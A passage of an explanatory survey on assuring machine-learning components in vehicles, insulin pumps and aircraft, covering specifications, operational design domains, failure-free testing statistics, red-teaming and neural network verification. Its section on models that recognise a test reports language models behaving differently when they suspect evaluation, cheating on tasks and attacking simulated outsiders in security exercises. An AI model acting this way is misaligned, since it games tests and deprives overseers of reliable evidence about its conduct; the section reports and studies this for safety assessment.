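Turning a risk into a requirement loses much less when the learned component controls something instead of recognising objects. Suppose a network receives two numbers, the car's speed v and the distance to an obstacle, and decides when to brake. If the car takes t seconds to react and then slows at a rate a, it needs v × t + v²/(2a) metres to stop. At 70 km/h, with a reaction time of half a second and a deceleration of 8 m/s², that is about 33 metres. The specification is that the network must command full braking whenever the distance to the obstacle is no longer than the stopping distance. Every term is a physical quantity, and the main omission is the chance that the assumptions about the brakes and the road are wrong.

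*Challenges of engineering safe and secure highly automated vehicles* (2021) draws the same contrast. Engineers can define robustness to small input changes exactly, but it is unclear how to specify formally that perception should detect "all and only the elements that impact control decisions".

Engineers can, however, use the exact part to set a tolerance for the inexact part. Rueß and Burton start from a set S of safe states and work out the controller's "weakest precondition", the set of all perceived situations in which the controller's action keeps the system in S. Perception must then produce a result in that set whenever the true state is in S. For example, if the controller brakes once the reported distance falls to 40 metres and the car needs 33 metres to stop, perception may overstate the distance by up to 7 metres. Unlike the 93%, this tolerance is derived from what the car needs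 to stay safe.

*Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) describes a similar tool, the perception contract, which specifies the set of outputs that perception may produce for each true state. With this contract, engineers can prove that a car stays in its lane as long as the real network's outputs stay within those sets. It is harder to show that they do so for every image, because nobody has a formula that gives the true distance from the pixels.

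### The argument that nobody can fully specify perception

Salay and Czarnecki (2018), in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, examined how far learned components fit the car safety standard ISO 26262. Their argument has four premises:

1. A vehicle that moves among people has to recognise human categories, such as "pedestrian".
2. Rules can capture these categories only in part, and the rest has to come from examples.
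3. The standard assumes that engineers have completely specified each component's safety requirements, so that they can check every refinement against the level above.
4. Training data cannot replace a specification, because they cover only the recorded cases and may be unrepresentative.

If all four are true, engineers cannot apply the standard in its current form to learned perception. Salay and Czarnecki estimate that without a specification, about half of the standard's verification and testing methods no longer apply, when each method is weighted by how strongly the standard recommends it.

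One reply is to relax the third premise and specify what can be specified. Salay and Czarnecki suggest sufficient conditions (a standing figure with a connected head, torso, arms and legs is a pedestrian) and necessary ones (a pedestrian is less than eight feet tall). They also suggest invariants, which require the output to stay the same when the input changes in certain ways. For example, moving the content of an image one pixel to the right should not change the classification of a pedestrian.

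Invariants seem the most useful of these, because they do not require a definition of a pedestrian. The other conditions have what Salay and Czarnecki call a grounding problem, since "leg" and "torso" are as hard to define in pixels as "pedestrian". *CAMUS* (2019) proposes building specifications with a simulator, where the position of each pedestrian is a known parameter of the scene. This solves the problem for simulated images, but does not establish how closely they match real ones.

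Another approach replaces the rule with a statistical requirement. *The missing link* (2021) treats a perception task as a function T that gives the correct output for every image, and the component as a function C that approximates T. An engineer can then limit the probability that C and T differ on the images the car will encounter. Nobody has to write T down, because people can label a sample of images.

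*Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) applies a related idea to an aircraft on a taxiway. The aircraft's perception system outputs a set of possible positions that contains the true one with a probability the user chooses, and the aircraft takes only actions that are acceptably safe given that set. The guarantee assumes that training and future data are exchangeable, which roughly means that future data resemble the training data.

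The remaining reply is to specify the system around the network, which avoids the first premise. A car that avoids every object does not need to distinguish pedestrians from other objects, and Salay and Czarnecki suggest that engineers may be able to specify "object or no object" completely and program it without machine learning. The line of code that blocks insulin below 70 works in the same way. But this approach works only if the safe action is nearly harmless. Withholding insulin at 69 usually is, but braking at full power for a traffic cone is not, and SMIRK has to avoid this kind of ghost braking.

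All these replies start from the premise that no complete definition of a pedestrian exists. Their only objection is to the claim that a safety argument needs one. That objection is probably right, provided that someone states the remaining error rate and the conditions under which that rate holds.

### The operational design domain

The operational design domain (ODD) is the list of those conditions. For a vehicle, it usually covers road type, weather, time of day, speed and other traffic. SMIRK's ODD is deliberately narrow: single-lane asphalt roads in open country, speeds up to 70 km/h, clear daytime weather, no other traffic, and at most one pedestrian, who stands still or moves in a straight line at a constant speed. Claims about SMIRK hold only under these conditions, so the 7% limit does not apply to two people crossing together or to one person at dusk.

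A narrow ODD makes the requirements easier to meet, but the vehicle will sometimes leave it. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025), which uses automated trucks as its example, treats such exits as inevitable on open roads. The truck must therefore also measure the conditions correctly, recognise when they are outside the ODD's limits, and then reach a "minimal risk condition", for example by stopping in a safe place.

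Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, tested how well a system can recognise an exit. Their network finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. The ODD gives numerical ranges for the aircraft's position and angles, such as a distance of 0.08 to 3 nautical miles and a roll of at most 10 degrees either way, and also requires clear daylight. They used three runtime monitors:

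- An ODD monitor compares the measured position and angles with the permitted ranges.
- An out-of-distribution monitor looks for images unlike the training data, using simple properties such as brightness.
- An out-of-model-scope monitor looks for signs of failure in the network's internal values.

The operational design domain (ODD) excluded fog, but the ODD monitor could not detect it because the data contained no weather measurements. In the heaviest fog, the out-of-distribution monitor rejected 96% of the images that the network got wrong, but also 94% of those the network got right.

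The network was wrong on about 20% of 2,212 ordinary test images. The three monitors together caught about half of these errors, but they also rejected many images that the network had handled correctly, amounting to 31% of all the images. As a result, the error rate among the images that passed fell only from 20% to 18%. The network was small and the scoring strict, so a better system would probably do better. Still, a maker who claims that a product will detect when it leaves its ODD needs separate evidence for this.

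### General-purpose models

Khlaaf proposes extending the ODD to AI-based systems in general, including models that can do many tasks. Khlaaf's taxonomy has five categories:

- the application or domain, such as health or law
- the people involved, from end users to those who label the data
- the "vector", meaning the interface or attack surface through which harm can arise
- protected characteristics, such as age or disability
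- assets, such as data and computing equipment

An assessor works through these categories separately for each intended use. Khlaaf compares this to aviation, where regulators approve a particular design against specific requirements and have no standard procedure for approving a "generic" vehicle.

Suppose the maker of the insulin pump adds a language model that answers wearers' questions. The domain is health, some users are children, the interface is a chat window and the assets include medical records. One hazard is a wrong answer about a dose, which could lead to the testable requirement that the assistant never recommends a dose. A law firm that used the same model would need a different assessment.

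The main objection is that a general-purpose model has no natural boundary. According to *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025), its uses have no common purpose and tend to share only technical properties, such as the model's size, that do not correspond to any particular harm. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026), a study of policing, adds that developers of a narrow system had to decide on its task and data to build it, so others could in principle inspect those decisions. An organisation can adopt a general-purpose model without making those decisions.

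In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) list setting boundaries as an unsolved problem. They observe that developers of the most advanced models mostly rely on capability thresholds (levels of ability that trigger safeguards), whereas aviation sets limits on the likelihood of harm in a stated context.

The objection is strong against a single assessment of the whole model, but Khlaaf rejects that too. Assessing each use separately sets the boundary for the product instead of the model, so the product's maker can choose it. Enforcing that boundary is harder. A truck can measure rain, but no sensor can detect that a conversation has moved from pump settings to chest pain. A developer who releases a model for any purpose also has no finite list of uses to assess. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025) concludes that for many safety-critical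 uses, engineers would do better to build a simpler model or find another solution.

### Often enough, or every time

SMIRK's requirements all come from hazards. Borg and colleagues left out security because ISO 21448, the standard they followed, covers foreseeable misuse but excludes attacks. A requirement that comes from a threat has a different logical form:

- **From a hazard:** over the inputs expected in use, the probability of a dangerous output must be no more than p.
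- **From a threat:** for every input that the attacker can bring about, the output must be acceptable.

A network can meet the hazard requirement but fail the threat requirement, because an attacker can exploit a rare input, such as the printed pattern on the lorry. If a patterned jacket always hid its wearer from SMIRK's network, the miss rate could stay below 7% even though the emergency braking never worked for that person.

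The threat analysis has to define which inputs the attacker can produce. An attacker who can tamper slightly with the camera's data might be able to produce every image within a small distance ε of the original, which is the set used in the definition of local resilience. One with a fabric printer can put any pattern that fits on a jacket in front of the camera, at any angle and in any light. A proof for the first attacker does not cover the second, because the jacket changes a few pixels by a large amount.

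The ODD does not exclude attacks either. Dario and colleagues point out that an adversarial image can lie inside the ODD and resemble the training data. The statistical guarantee for the taxiing aircraft also fails against an attacker, who can choose inputs unlike past ones.

If the network cannot meet a requirement for every reachable input, engineers can try to meet it with the surrounding system, but the design may help against one attack and not another. SMIRK brakes only when the radar detects an object and the network identifies it as a pedestrian. An attacker therefore has to satisfy both conditions to cause ghost braking, but has to defeat only one to make SMIRK miss a pedestrian.

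## What testing can establish

A requirement derived from a hazard sets a limit p on the probability of a dangerous output in normal use. A tester can check the limit by running the product many times and counting the dangerous outputs. The number of runs needed grows as p shrinks, and for the strictest limits it is far more than any manufacturer could carry out.

### How many failure-free trials

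If a product fails with probability p in each trial, it passes n independent trials in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. After n passes, the tester wants to rule out a failure rate of p or worse. The usual standard, 95% confidence, is that a product with that failure rate would have had at most a 5% chance of passing every trial. Writing α for the 5%, the condition is (1 − p)^n ≤ α, which gives

n ≥ ln(α) / ln(1 − p).

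For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, and ln(0.05) is about −3, so n is about 3/p.

| Claim | Failure-free evidence at 95% confidence | What that would take |
|---|---|---|
| At most one failure in 1,000 doses | 2,995 doses | Ten days for one pump that doses every five minutes |
| At most one death in 100 million miles, roughly the rate on US roads | 300 million miles | Almost 14 years for 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour |
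| At most one failure in a billion flight hours | 3 billion hours | About 340 years for 1,000 aircraft that never land |

The test can also reject good products. A pump that fails once in 2,000 doses fails half as often as the first claim allows, but it has only a 22% chance of getting through 2,995 doses without a failure. A pump would have to fail only about once in 28,000 doses to have a 90% chance of passing. The tester can plan to allow one failure, but then needs about 4,740 doses.

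By the same rule, even with no dangerous overdoses, the 300 hours of the University of Virginia's insulin trial would support only the claim that such overdoses happen less than once per 100 hours.

### The strictest targets and three ways around them

The last row of the table is the aviation limit for a safety-critical function such as flight control, which *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) gives as one failure in a billion hours. Researchers in software reliability concluded in the early 1990s that nobody can demonstrate such a rate by testing the finished software. If a tester starts by treating every failure rate as equally likely, then after n failure-free hours the chance of another n failure-free hours is only about one half. Aviation engineers therefore set the numerical limit for the whole function and rely on rigorous development for the software in it.

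Testers rarely start without evidence about a component, and that evidence can reduce the number of trials they need. Suppose engineers are already 90% sure, from the way they built and checked a component, that it contains no dangerous fault. Bayes' rule then gives 95% confidence after about 0.75/p failure-free trials instead of 3/p, even if any faulty version would fail only just above the limit. For the aviation target, that is still 750 million hours. Engineers who began 95% sure would need no tests, so most of the confidence comes from the earlier evidence, which somebody has to justify. It is hard to justify such confidence that a camera network has no dangerous fault. The requirements for SMIRK, the simulated emergency braking system, allow it to miss up to 7% of pedestrians at close range. A formal proof could justify a similar belief about a narrower property.

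Simulation makes the number of hours manageable. Ten thousand simulators running at 100 times real speed would complete three billion hours in about four months. But they would measure the product's failure rate only in simulation. If the simulator omits a situation that occurs once in a million hours in the real world, and the product fails in it, the true failure rate is a thousand times the aviation limit, however many simulated hours were completed without failure.

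Testers can also speed up the work by concentrating on difficult cases. If only one mile in a thousand contains anything that could lead to a fatal crash, testing 300,000 of those miles provides as much evidence as 300 million miles of ordinary driving. This works only if the tester knows how common the difficult miles are and is right that the others are harmless. A learned component makes the second condition doubtful, because it can fail on scenes that look easy to a person.

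The third reply is to design the product so that no single part has to be so reliable. If an accident requires two independent parts to fail in the same hour, each may fail about once in 32,000 hours, and each can be tested with a feasible 95,000 failure-free hours. But the parts may not fail independently. For example, two networks trained on similar images may both fail in the same fog. If the second part fails in 1% of the hours in which the first does, the pair fails about 300 times as often as the target allows. Measuring joint failures directly would again take three billion hours. The design works best when the second part is of a different kind, such as a radar or a written rule that blocks insulin at low glucose readings.

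### What the formula assumes

The formula holds only if the tester draws the trials from the conditions of use, the trials are independent, and the product stays the same. Learned components violate these assumptions more easily than conventional products do.

A network might misread one clear scene in 10,000 and one foggy scene in 20. On a test set with 0.1% fog, its error rate is about 1.5 in 10,000. In a region where 5% of scenes are foggy, the same network's error rate is about 17 times as high. A tester who knows about the fog can correct for it, but the relevant condition may be something nobody thought to record. For language models, it can be as small as the layout of a prompt. Levy and Perl cite work in which minor changes of form that preserved meaning switched leading models between refusing and complying with harmful requests 5% to 20% of the time.

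Trials are not independent when their results share a cause. A camera that records 30 images a second produces 3,000 images in under two minutes, but they may all show the same pedestrian in the same light. Similarly, the insulin trial's 300 hours came from only 15 adults. If the network's dangerous doses depend on the wearer's body, the trial has only 15 independent observations, and even with no overdoses, up to 18% of wearers could be at risk. Copies of the same network also share their faults, and *Science of Safe AI* notes that a whole fleet choosing the same unsafe action does more harm than one bad driver.

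The product also has to stay the same, but developers retrain networks, often because a test failed. Retraining can change every weight, so earlier passes no longer count towards the claim. Repeated attempts also make a lucky pass more likely. If a developer produces 20 versions, each with a failure rate exactly at the limit, and tests each on fresh data, the chance that at least one passes by luck is 64%. If the developer instead reuses the same test data and corrects the errors it reveals, the network gradually becomes fitted to that data.

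### Estimating rare failures from near misses

Counting failures ignores how confidently a network gives the right answer. Levy and Perl propose a certificate based on a method that uses this margin. A public authority sets an acceptable failure probability, δ, and the range of input changes, ε, within which the product must work. The developer then measures whether the network's failure probability stays below δ. This separates the decision about acceptable risk from the measurement, which anyone with access to the product can repeat without seeing the network's weights.

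The measuring tool, RoMA, starts from one input, such as an image of a pedestrian, and makes many copies, each randomly altered by at most ε. For each copy, it records the network's highest confidence in any wrong answer. It then checks whether these scores follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) and, if necessary, transforms them to fit one better. From that distribution, it calculates how often confidence in a wrong answer would exceed a chosen threshold. A second tool, gRoMA, repeats this for many images of the same category and averages the results.

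Suppose the wrong-answer scores average 0.2 with a standard deviation of 0.05, and the threshold is 0.5, six standard deviations above the average. If the scores are normally distributed, only about one in a billion lies beyond the threshold. A few thousand copies could thus produce an estimate that would otherwise take billions of pass-or-fail trials. But the estimate relies on a part of the curve where no scores have been observed. If the tester knew only the average and standard deviation, the strongest guarantee would be that at most one score in 37 lies beyond the threshold. A test of normality on a few thousand scores checks mainly the middle of the curve, so it can't justify claiming one in a billion instead of one in 37.

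Levy and Perl's experiments are encouraging at a much coarser scale. On aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 neurons, an exact method can calculate the true probability. RoMA's estimates were within 1% of it and took under 16 minutes, while the exact method took hours and timed out after 24 hours on slightly larger problems. In another experiment, on language models given text with random typing errors, the scores were often not normally distributed, which voids the formal guarantee, but the estimates of 94.44% and 93.94% were still close to the true values of 94.61% and 93.84%. These results support RoMA as a fast way to measure robustness to within about a percentage point, an error ten million times as large as a target of one in a billion.

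The averaging step brings back the problem of sample size. Levy and Perl bound its error with Hoeffding's inequality, which requires ln(1/α)/(2t²) images to estimate an average to within t. At 99% confidence, a margin of one percentage point takes about 23,000 images. They propose a target of one in a billion and note that developers can calculate the sample size in advance, but they don't give the figure. Matching that margin at 99% confidence takes about 2.3 × 10^18 images, half a billion times as many as the simple failure-free formula requires. They acknowledge that Hoeffding's inequality is very conservative.

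Levy and Perl use the example of an emergency braking camera, with separate risk budgets for glare, a scratched lens and sensor noise. They weight each budget by how often the car meets that condition, and the total must stay below one failure in a billion hours. The example contains no measurements, and they leave a full trial on a real product to future work. They also compare a probability per altered image with a limit per hour. At 30 images a second, an hour contains 108,000 images, so if every misreading counted as a failure, the limit per image would have to be about 100,000 times stricter.

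A larger gap is that gRoMA assesses only images the network originally classified correctly. A pedestrian whom the network misses in the original image drops out of the calculation, so a network with SMIRK's permitted miss rate could still get an excellent score. The certificate would therefore need to be accompanied by an ordinary error count. The method looks useful with that addition and with targets nearer one in a thousand than one in a billion.

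### Searching for failures on purpose

RoMA alters its images at random, and Levy and Perl explicitly exclude deliberate attacks. They warn that random sampling can miss a narrow but catastrophic weakness. If the network fails on one in a trillion of the permitted alterations, a billion random samples would have a 0.1% chance of finding a failure. An attacker with a copy of the network may need only a few hundred steps to find one, at each step calculating which small change to the image makes the wrong answer more likely and then making that change.

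Adversarial testing uses this kind of search, and red-teaming applies it to a whole product, with people or AI agents playing the attacker. Both look for a single failure by any available route, so their inputs are deliberately unlike normal use. If 50 of 1,000 attacks succeed, that does not mean the product fails 5% of the time in normal use. The 3/p rule also does not apply when all 1,000 attacks fail, because a better attacker might succeed on the first attempt.

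A failed search for an attack is evidence of how difficult the attack is. If two experts with a copy of the network search for a month and find nothing, an analyst using the ISO/SAE 21434 points scheme has some reason to rate the attack as requiring more than that effort, provided the red team's resources were recorded. This result belongs in the threat analysis, separate from measured failure rates, which belong in the hazard analysis. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) makes a similar separation, using fixed tests for known risks and adversarial audits for stress-testing.

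### Models that recognise a test

A pump controller gives the same dose for the same readings on a test bench as on a wearer, but a general-purpose language model may behave differently in a test because its input often contains clues that the situation is artificial. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, the user cheema distinguishes evaluation awareness, the ability to recognise a test, from evaluation invariance, behaving the same way whether or not the model believes it is being tested. If a model is invariant, test results can still be evidence of how it behaves in use, even when it recognises the test.

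Models have quickly become more aware of when they are being tested. The AI Security Institute (AISI) asked models to tell its simulated coding tasks from records of real use, and *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) reports that all of them did little better than chance. In a later round that included Claude Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7, AISI found that every model could reliably tell the difference when asked. In December 2026, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) described further pre-release tests. *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that in 96% of runs of one of these tests, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated.

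A model may consider that it is being tested without believing it, or believe it without changing its behaviour. As a worst case, though, suppose the maker of the insulin pump tests its chat assistant with 2,995 questions about doses, and the assistant never recommends a dose. If the model recognised the test in 96% of the conversations and behaved more carefully in those, only about 120 conversations would be informative. They would support an upper limit on the failure rate of one in 40, instead of one in 1,000. If the model recognised every test, running more conversations would not help.

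The bias can also run the other way. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, an AISI study, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) placed eight models in simulated cybersecurity exercises to see whether they would attack outsiders. A model may attack because it realises the outsiders are simulated and nobody can get hurt, which makes it look worse than it is. It may also hold back because it realises its conduct is being tested, which makes it look better than it is. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of runs that the results it was receiving were fabricated, so its attacks are hard to interpret. Mythos 5 raised the possibility that its conduct was being tested in only 2% of runs, but identified this purpose 45% of the time when asked afterwards. Later Anthropic models attacked far less often but also recognised the test far more often, so Järviniemi and colleagues cannot say how much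 of the improvement is real.

Experiments that vary what a model is told about a test give mixed results. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models in safety tests and in similar real use at OpenAI. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the test's correct or incorrect purpose shifted the results substantially in opposite directions. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, by the LessWrong user peralice (2026), reports a quick experiment that added one line telling the model that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The line reduced Claude Fable 5.2's rate of cheating from 34% to 7%, but the earlier Fable 5.1's rate fell only from 57% to 53%. The result is tentative, but it suggests that a finding about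 one version may not hold for the next.

Developers may also make a model aware of being tested without intending to. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) reports that the share of cases in which OpenAI's o3 mentioned being tested rose from 2% to over 20% during training meant to improve its capabilities. A model can also be aware of a test without mentioning it. Anthropic examined the internal activity of Mythos 5.2 and, as cheema reports, found signs that awareness of a test had shaped a concrete choice in 43% of its audit transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. Anthropic published little about the direction or size of the effect, which a tester would need to correct a failure rate. Hsu and Arnesen's comparison with real use offers a way to measure the effect, but developers can make that comparison only once a product is in use.

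## What formal verification can establish

A requirement derived from a threat has to hold for every input the attacker can produce. A formal proof can establish this if its mathematical model matches the product, whereas testing a sample of inputs cannot.

### A proof by hand

A provable property consists of a set of inputs and a relation that the output must satisfy for each of them. A verifier, the program that attempts the proof, searches for a counterexample, which is an input in the set whose output violates the relation. The property holds if the verifier proves that none exists.

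Most verifiers work on networks of ReLU neurons. Each neuron adds up its weighted inputs to get a sum s, then outputs s if s is positive and 0 otherwise. The output is a linear function of s on either side of zero, so the difficulty is determining which side applies.

Suppose an insulin controller has just two such neurons. It rescales the blood sugar reading to x = (reading − 110)/40, so readings from 70 to 230 become values from −1 to 3. The neurons output h₁ = max(0, x) and h₂ = max(0, x − 1), and the dose is y = h₁ − h₂ units of insulin. The requirement is that the dose never exceeds 1.2 units for any reading from 70 to 230. A verifier could prove this in three steps:

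1. **Interval bounds.** Over the whole range, h₁ lies between 0 and 3 and h₂ between 0 and 2, so y is at most 3 − 0 = 3. This is too weak, because h₁ is 3 only at a reading of 230 and h₂ is 0 only up to 150.
2. **Linear bounds.** If a neuron's sum can lie anywhere between a negative number l and a positive number u, its output is at least 0, at least s, and at most u(s − l)/(u − l). This gives h₁ ≤ 0.75(x + 1) and h₂ ≥ 0.75(x − 1). Subtracting gives y ≤ 1.5, which is closer but still not enough.
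3. **Splitting.** The verifier now treats the two sides of the first neuron separately. If x is at most 0, both neurons output 0 and so does the controller. If x is at least 0, then h₁ is exactly x and h₂ is at least x − 1, so y is at most x − (x − 1) = 1. The dose stays below 1.2 in both cases, which completes the proof.

If training had produced a weight of −0.8 on the second neuron instead of −1, the same search would find a counterexample. At a reading of 230, the dose would be 3 − 0.8 × 2 = 1.4 units. An engineer could confirm this by testing the pump with that reading.

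Engineers call the first two steps "bound propagation" and call their combination with splitting "branch and bound". A verifier can also record which inequalities it combined in each branch, and in what proportions. *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (Gokavarapu, 2025) describes such records as certificates that a much simpler program can check with exact arithmetic. The certificate for the last branch above amounts to one subtraction.

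Each undecided neuron can double the number of cases, so 300 of them could produce 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Verifiers are practical only because good bounds close most branches early and because deciding one neuron often decides others, as it did here when x was at most 0.

### From Reluplex to the 2026 competition

Reluplex (2017) was one of the first verifiers that could in principle settle any such question about a ReLU network. It extended the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear inequalities. Its developers tested it on ACAS Xu, a set of 45 small networks that advise an aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each network has 300 neurons and takes five numbers describing the positions and movements of two aircraft. It scores five possible advisories, and the one with the lowest score is chosen.

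The developers wrote ten properties for these networks. For example, a network must not advise "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is directly ahead and approaching. Four of the properties are checked on all 45 networks and the other six on one network each, for a total of 186 checks. The original checks took from seconds to days, and some never finished.

Those questions are still part of VNN-COMP, an annual competition for verifiers that began in 2020. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) reports that three tools now settle all 186, with a time limit of 116 seconds each. The property holds in 139 cases and fails in 47. The competition has grown from 16 main benchmarks in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*) to 24 in 2026.

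The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bounds with splitting and runs on graphics processors. It settled 3,164 of the 3,373 questions in the main track, or 94%. SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal tool that uses linear bounds without splitting, settled 46%. The table shows the winner's results on some of the benchmarks.

| Network | Parameters | Questions | Proved | Counterexample found | Undecided |
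|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu collision avoidance | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 1,080 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Tiny ImageNet image classifier | 3.6 million | 200 | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic-sign recognition | 0.9–1.8 million | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |

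The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. Some of the VGG-16 questions allow only one pixel to change, which leaves few neurons undecided. The vision transformers are about 2,000 times smaller, but they contain operations that are harder to bound than ReLU, and every pixel may change. Their number of layers had already been reduced, and the questions that a simple method could answer had been removed. No tool proved any property for the traffic signs.

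### What remains out of reach

Image classifiers that are easy to verify tend to be less accurate. One of the 2026 benchmarks uses networks trained to be provably robust on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. Ordinary classifiers classify well over 90% of these photographs correctly. The first network in the benchmark classifies 84% correctly, and the winning tool could prove for 66% that the classification stays correct when every pixel changes by up to 0.8% of its range. A network trained for changes of up to 3% classifies 57% correctly, and for 35% the classification provably stays correct under such changes.

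A wider version of the first network is slightly more accurate, at 85%, but the share of images for which the tool can prove it robust falls to 60%. The tool ran out of time on 14% of the images, so the true share could be between 60% and 75%. The wider network may be more robust than the first, but the tool could not prove this within the limit of 1,000 seconds per image.

Properties about meaning are harder still to verify, and *Science of Safe AI* notes that verifiers often cannot handle them. The two sentence classifiers in the table show one workaround. One has to recognise when a user asks whether it is human, and the other deals with medical questions. Researchers paraphrased each sentence, used a language model to turn the versions into lists of numbers, and drew the smallest box that contained them all. The verifier then checked every point in the box. This gives a proof about the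 classifier, but the box may leave out other paraphrases and include points that match no sentence. The proof also does not cover the language model that produced the numbers. None of the main benchmarks involves verifying a complete language model.

### From a dosing network to a patient

A bound on one dose does not show that a patient is safe, because doses add up. *Vancomycert* (Sirman, Conway and colleagues, 2026) connects a proof about a neural network to a proof about a whole course of treatment. The example is vancomycin, an antibiotic that can damage the kidneys if its concentration in the blood gets too high. A network with 192 hidden neurons uses the patient's drug concentration, temperature, white blood cell count, age and weight to choose a dose every 12 hours.

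The proof uses a simple model of the body. After a dose D, the concentration at time t rises by

D × kₐ / (V(kₐ − kₑ)) × (e^(−kₑt) − e^(−kₐt)),

where kₐ is the rate at which the body absorbs the drug, kₑ the rate at which it eliminates it, and V the volume through which the drug spreads. The rise peaks at a time that depends only on the two rates, so the peak is a fixed number κ times the dose. If c is the concentration when the network chooses a dose, and L is the safe limit, the network must satisfy

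c + κD ≤ L.

This is a linear inequality, so an ordinary verifier can check it. Sirman and colleagues used one called Marabou. They then used Rocq, a proof assistant that checks every step of a proof, to show that the inequality is enough to keep the concentration within the limit. If the concentration is within the limit when the network chooses a dose, it stays within the limit until the next one, because the new dose adds at most L − c and earlier doses are past their peak. The same argument applies to each later dose, so the result holds for any number of doses. Verifiers that follow a system forward in time cannot prove this for any number of doses, because their approximation errors grow with every time step.

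The two proofs also have to be about the same quantities, but the patient's temperature is in degrees and the network receives a rescaled number. Slides from the Topos Institute (2025) divide such a proof into parts about the environment, the network and the translation between them, with question marks beside the translation. Sirman and colleagues wrote the property and the rescaling once in the Vehicle language, which produces both the queries for Marabou and the statement for Rocq.

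They found the key inequality by hand. For more complicated systems, researchers often train a second network, called a barrier function, which assigns a number to every state. The number must be at least zero in every starting state and negative in every unsafe state, and it must never fall below zero as the system runs. If all three conditions hold, the system can never reach an unsafe state. *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues, 2025) identifies proving these conditions as the main bottleneck and uses linear bounds to handle larger networks.

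Special structure can help far more. In *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity*, Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour (2026) certified a network of oscillators with 13,659 state variables. They assumed that the system is monotone, which means that raising any variable never lowers any variable at a later time. Under this assumption, checking a limited number of boundary cases is enough, but someone has to justify the assumption for the real system.

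### What the proof leaves open

**The specification may be wrong.** Sirman and colleagues define the total concentration as the sum of what the controller's own doses contribute. Vancomycin already in the blood at the start affects the first dose but is missing from that sum, so the printed theorem does not limit the true total for a patient who begins with some. Including the leftover drug should fix this easily, since after absorption its concentration only falls. Rocq could not have caught the omission, because it checks the proof of a statement, not whether the statement is the one a doctor needs.

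The specification is also one-sided, because a network that gave almost no antibiotic would satisfy it while the infection killed the patient. Sirman and colleagues acknowledge that they did not evaluate how well their network treats patients.

**The model of the world may be wrong.** The vancomycin model assumes that patients swallow the drug, but hospitals give it through a drip for severe infections because the gut absorbs very little. Even if the equations are right, the parameter values may not fit the patient. Suppose the concentration is at 60% of the limit and the network gives a dose that should add another 40%. If the patient's volume V is 20% smaller than the model assumes, the dose adds 50% instead, and the concentration reaches 110% of the limit.

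**The verifier may have bugs.** In the 2026 competition, tools lost 15 times as many points for a wrong answer as they earned for a right one. The organisers still counted 94 incorrect results from NeuralSAT, which came fourth, and one from the winner. These counts include missing or invalid counterexamples, so not every incorrect result is a false proof.

False proofs are harder to detect, because the organisers normally learn of one only when another tool finds a counterexample. On the vision transformer benchmark, the tool ACT reported that all 200 properties hold, while the winner proved only 123. ACT may be right, but the benchmark's creators had removed the images they could find an attack for, so a program that always answered "holds" would probably also have received full marks. Proof certificates would settle such cases, and Ladner and colleagues want to require them in the long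 term. Vancomycert also lacks certificates. Its Rocq proof assumes that Marabou's result is correct, so a bug in Marabou could invalidate the whole proof.

**The deployed code may calculate differently.** Proofs usually assume exact arithmetic, whereas a pump's processor rounds every result. If a network's largest dose is exactly at the limit, rounding can push it slightly over. The competition therefore lets a tool keep its points if the output of its counterexample falls short of a violation by no more than 0.0001, but does not count that counterexample against a tool that proved the property. Ladner and colleagues admit that the software they use to run the networks also rounds, so the rule makes borderline verdicts repeatable but does not ensure that they are correct.

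A manufacturer can reduce this problem by proving a stricter limit than it needs or by verifying the program itself. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) provides 912 C programs for testing tools that take the second approach. The programs range from the functions of single neurons to whole networks.

The last two gaps are technical, and certificates and safety margins can largely close them. The first two require someone who understands the patient.

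### Prove the network or guard it

In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) contrast two views. On the "trustworthiness" view, engineers try to justify confidence in the learned component itself through careful training, testing and analysis. On the "dependability" view, engineers assume that the component will sometimes fail and surround it with simpler guards. Bloomfield and Rushby would put most of the effort into the second approach. They argue that testing alone cannot demonstrate the failure rates that the most critical systems need, so engineers can trust a component only if they understand almost completely how it works. They consider such an understanding infeasible for learned components.

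Vancomycert proves that a network satisfies the inequality, but its argument in Rocq holds for any way of choosing doses that does so. Engineers could therefore add a guard, a line of code after the network that reduces any dose above (L − c)/κ to that value. The guarded network satisfies the inequality whatever the network outputs, so the result about the patient follows without a proof about the network. The result also still holds after retraining, whereas someone would have to repeat the network proof for the new weights.

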